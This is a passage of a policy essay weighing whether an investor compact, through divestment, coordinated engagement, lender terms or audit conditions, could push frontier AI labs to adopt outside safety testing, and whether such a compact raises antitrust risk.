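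Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, give a more general reason for doubt. When an investor sells shares in protest, the price has to fall a little to attract a buyer. The company then has a higher cost of capital, which is the return it must offer investors to raise money, and fewer of its projects are worth funding. The size of the effect depends on three numbers, which a standard model of the stock market combines roughly like this:

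rise in cost of capital = A × d × (1 − ρ²) × φ ÷ (1 − φ)

Here φ is the share of investors' money that joins the boycott, d is the boycotted companies' share of the market, ρ is the correlation between their returns and those of other companies, and A reflects how much investors want to be paid for bearing risk. The last term, φ ÷ (1 − φ), measures how many extra boycotted shares the remaining investors have to hold. If the boycotted shares move almost in step with the rest of the market (ρ close to 1), a tiny discount is enough to persuade those investors to hold them.

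Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of American stock market wealth and shun about a quarter of companies. On those figures, the boycott raises the shunned companies' cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies* reports an earlier estimate of 0.35 basis points, and one of only 8 basis points using a trade group's much higher figure for ethical investment. Berk and van Binsbergen also found that share prices changed little when companies joined or left the index tracked by the largest social index fund.

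AI companies also make up about a quarter of the world's stock market, so we can use the formula to estimate roughly what the compact could do. The table is based on the assumption that a 2% boycott has an effect of 0.44 basis points, and only φ varies.

| Share of investors' money in the boycott | Rise in cost of capital (basis points) | Extra cost per year on $100 billion of new capital |
|---|---|---|
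| 2% | 0.44 | $4.4 million |
| 10% | 2.4 | $24 million |
| 36% | 12 | $120 million |
| 80% | 86 | $860 million |

If every institution in Friedman's $75 trillion joined the compact and held the average 48% of its assets in shares, the compact would control about $36 trillion, or about 36% of a $100 trillion world stock market. The signatories of the $3.7 trillion statement would control less than 2%. In the earlier example, safety testing cost an AI company $2 billion. Even with full membership, the extra cost of raising $100 billion would take more than 16 years to reach that sum, so the company would do better to skip the tests.

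The model may understate the effect. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk's *The Price of Sin* (2009) found that tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares earned higher returns than comparable shares, as one would expect if many investors avoid them. A new lab's shares may also move less closely with the market than those of a large, mixed group of companies. But a boycott of one lab involves far fewer shares than a boycott of all AI companies, so other investors could absorb them more easily.

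A condition is also easier to satisfy than a boycott, which helps Friedman's case. An oil company can escape a fossil fuel boycott only by ceasing to be an oil company, but a lab can escape the compact's penalty by passing the audit. The penalty therefore only has to exceed the cost of complying. If an audit cost $20 million a year, a compact with 10% of investors' money might be enough. A compact that demanded a delay costing $2 billion would need far more members than anyone could plausibly recruit.

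Berk and van Binsbergen see little point in refusing to fund profitable projects, since other investors will step in. They think investors would do better to use their votes, or to pay for worthwhile projects that would otherwise lose money. At the LSE climate workshops in late 2025, investors were also sceptical about withholding money from large listed companies. But several thought their choices mattered for infrastructure, private companies and young growth companies, where money is harder to find. In 2021, frontier labs were young companies of this kind.

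### What coordinated engagement has achieved

The evidence is better for investors who act together and keep their shares. *Coordinated Engagements* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2026) covers 31 projects that the PRI organised between 2007 and 2015 on environmental and social issues. The projects involved 224 investors and 960 listed companies in 63 countries. A typical project brought together 26 investors, who worked mostly in private for about two years.

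Among the 1,077 engagements with a recorded result, 52.7% succeeded. The success rate was 23% to 31% higher when one or more investors led and the others supported them than when all had equal responsibility. The PRI decided which projects would have leaders, so investors did not just choose to lead the easiest cases. But nearly all the projects with leaders came later, when investors may have become better at engagement and companies more willing to listen. Dimson and colleagues tested for learning over time and think it is unlikely to explain the result.

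Many projects scored each company's policies, practices and disclosure before and after the project, and counted any increase as a success. By that standard, a lab that published a longer safety policy could count as a success even if it didn't change how it tested its models. Success rates ranged from 0% in a project on forests, where companies lacked the data that investors wanted, to 100% in one on climate lobbying.

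For companies approached by a group with a leader, yearly share returns compared with similar companies were 4.7% higher in the first two years than before the engagement. Companies approached by groups without leaders showed no significant change. Investors tended to pick companies that had been doing badly, so some recovery might have happened anyway, though Dimson and colleagues don't think this accounts for the gains. American trustees who must show a financial reason for joining could cite this result.

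For AI, the study suggests that a compact needs a named lead investor for each lab, preferably from the lab's own country, because local leaders did better. For most frontier labs that means an American fund, and American funds have the most to fear from lawsuits and politicians. Leading also takes a lot of time. Asset managers that led successful projects later attracted more money from clients, but a public pension fund whose members can't go elsewhere gets no such reward.

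### Could a lab find the money elsewhere?

Friedman wants sovereign wealth funds as founding members of the compact, but they are also among the investors most likely to replace a member that walks away from a lab. Singapore's GIC helped lead Anthropic's last private funding round, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investor, has invested in both OpenAI and xAI. A government that wants data centres at home, or early access to the best models, may accept a weaker audit to get them. If the compact recruited only pension funds and foundations, it could do little more than change who owns the labs.

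Technology companies could also replace the capital, and a compact would have less influence over them than over a venture fund. They often have non-financial goals when they back AI start-ups, according to ECGI's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. Amazon, for example, both invests in Anthropic and sells it computing capacity. The compact's members could raise the audit as Amazon shareholders, but Amazon would have to be willing to risk losing a very large customer over it.

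A lab could also fund itself from its own revenue. Alphabet's profits already support Google DeepMind, so a compact could deny Alphabet new capital for years without closing a single research project. Anthropic is more vulnerable because its cash at the end of September and the money it raised in November cover about $239 billion of its $895 billion in commitments. It has to find the remaining $656 billion or so from customers, lenders or new shareholders over the life of those contracts. It will hardly need the compact's members if its revenue grows as fast as it hopes. They could have real influence if growth is slower, but by then the lab might also be tempted to cut its spending on safety.

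### Do lenders have more leverage?

Lenders had more effect on South Africa than shareholders did. In 1985 Chase Manhattan stopped renewing short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. Within weeks the government suspended repayments on much of its foreign debt. The banks acted mainly because unrest made them fear losing their money, and partly because of public pressure at home.

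Lenders can have this power because a borrower must eventually repay or find a new lender, whereas a company never has to buy back the shares it has sold. A University of Cambridge report on divestment made the related point that fossil fuel companies get most of their new financing from bank loans and bonds. Lenders also have less reason than shareholders to accept risk, because they still earn only interest if a risky model makes a lab ten times more valuable.

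AI depends on borrowed money most for data centres, and a few lenders can supply much of it. In October 2025 the bond manager Pimco took about $18 billion of the $27 billion of debt for a Meta data centre in Louisiana. A lender of that size can negotiate terms, unlike a pension fund that owns 0.01% of Meta's shares. Pension funds and insurers supply much of the money that firms like Pimco lend.

The borrower is often a separate company that owns the data centre and has no say over how the lab renting the computers tests its models. The lender could insist that the lease require a safety audit. But it would be reluctant to enforce that requirement, because if the lab failed the audit and the lease ended, the data centre would be empty and there would be no rent to repay the loan.

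A higher interest rate would be easier to enforce. Some companies already have loans whose rate depends on meeting environmental targets. If a $20 billion data-centre loan cost an extra quarter of a percentage point whenever the lab had no current audit, the penalty would be $50 million a year, more than the $20 million audit in the example above. The lender would then earn more when the lab was less careful, so the extra interest could go to a fund for independent testing instead.

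The biggest technology companies would be harder to influence through their debt. They sell bonds to thousands of investors on standard terms, which a pension fund can usually only accept or decline. The LSE briefing paper lists debt financing among the more assertive tools that investors are considering, but warns that money is easy to replace. Alphabet, for example, can borrow for an office building and spend the cash this frees on training a model.

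### What would a lab have to prove?

Friedman says that existential risk from technology is a specific, quantifiable financial risk, and he models the compact's data pool on the Insurance Services Office. American insurers created this non-profit in 1971 to pool their loss records, because no single insurer had seen enough claims to price complicated risks. Pooling worked because insurers had records of many past losses, such as fires and burglaries. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes, so pooling data would not help investors estimate how likely one is.

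Portfolio averages would also hide changes at the companies that matter most. Suppose 2,400 of a fund's 3,000 holdings have had an AI safety audit, including four that develop frontier models. The fund would report 80%. If all four abandoned their audits, it would report 79.9%, which could still be above the benchmark. A compact concerned with catastrophe would therefore have to publish results for each frontier developer.

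The condition itself should be something an outsider can check before any harm occurs, with a yes or no answer. These examples would fit a frontier lab better than a general audit of AI governance:

| Possible condition | What would count as a pass | How a lab could pass and still be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | An independent body tested the released version for biological, cyber and loss-of-control dangers | The lab chose a lenient tester or allowed too little time |
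| A stopping rule | Before testing, the lab published the result that would stop a release and named the person who decides | It set the threshold so high that no model would reach it |
| Security | Outside experts tried to steal the model and the lab fixed the weaknesses they found | A foreign intelligence service has more time and money than the experts |
| Incident reports | The lab told a regulator or auditor about serious incidents within a fixed number of days | It avoided looking for incidents |

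Outside testing and a stopping rule are probably the best conditions to start with, since an investor without technical staff could confirm both from a signed report, though neither would prove that a model was safe. Members would need to agree beforehand on what happens after a failure. If the penalty applied only to new shares, bonds and loans, index funds could join without selling anything, and members would be less tempted to delay enforcement while the lab's shares were soaring.

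### Does the compact avoid competition law?

Friedman claims that there is "no antitrust risk" because the compact relies on disclosure and benchmarks and does not coordinate investors' portfolio decisions. He is nearly right about the benchmarks. Labs could not learn one another's prices or plans from pooled, anonymous figures on how many companies have safety audits, and each investor could use the figures as it liked. Publishing results for each lab would add little risk if they covered completed tests and left out future releases.

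Members who agree to refuse money to any lab that fails a shared standard are coordinating their portfolios, regardless of how Friedman describes it. Requiring an audit is easier to defend than requiring labs to slow down, because a lab that passes can still sell as much as it likes. But the Federal Trade Commission objected to advertising agencies' shared standard even though websites could, in principle, have met it.

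The Insurance Services Office model carries antitrust risk even for American insurers, who have a partial exemption from federal competition law that investors lack. In 1988, a group of states sued the office and several insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), alleging that reinsurers had threatened to withhold cover unless the office changed its standard policies. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court held that some of the alleged conduct could count as a boycott, which the exemption doesn't protect. The defendants later settled, and the office changed how it was run so that insurers no longer controlled it. The legal trouble came from the alleged threat to withhold cover, and the office continued to pool data after the settlement.

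In a safer version, a non-profit could publish each lab's test results, perhaps with money from foundations, and each asset owner would decide alone whether to lend, buy new shares or keep its manager. Some funds would set strict conditions and others none. A lab would face less pressure than under a binding compact, and each fund could still rely on the others to set conditions. But a single pension fund could start now by requiring, in its next contract with a manager, that the manager not buy new shares or bonds from any lab without outside testing.
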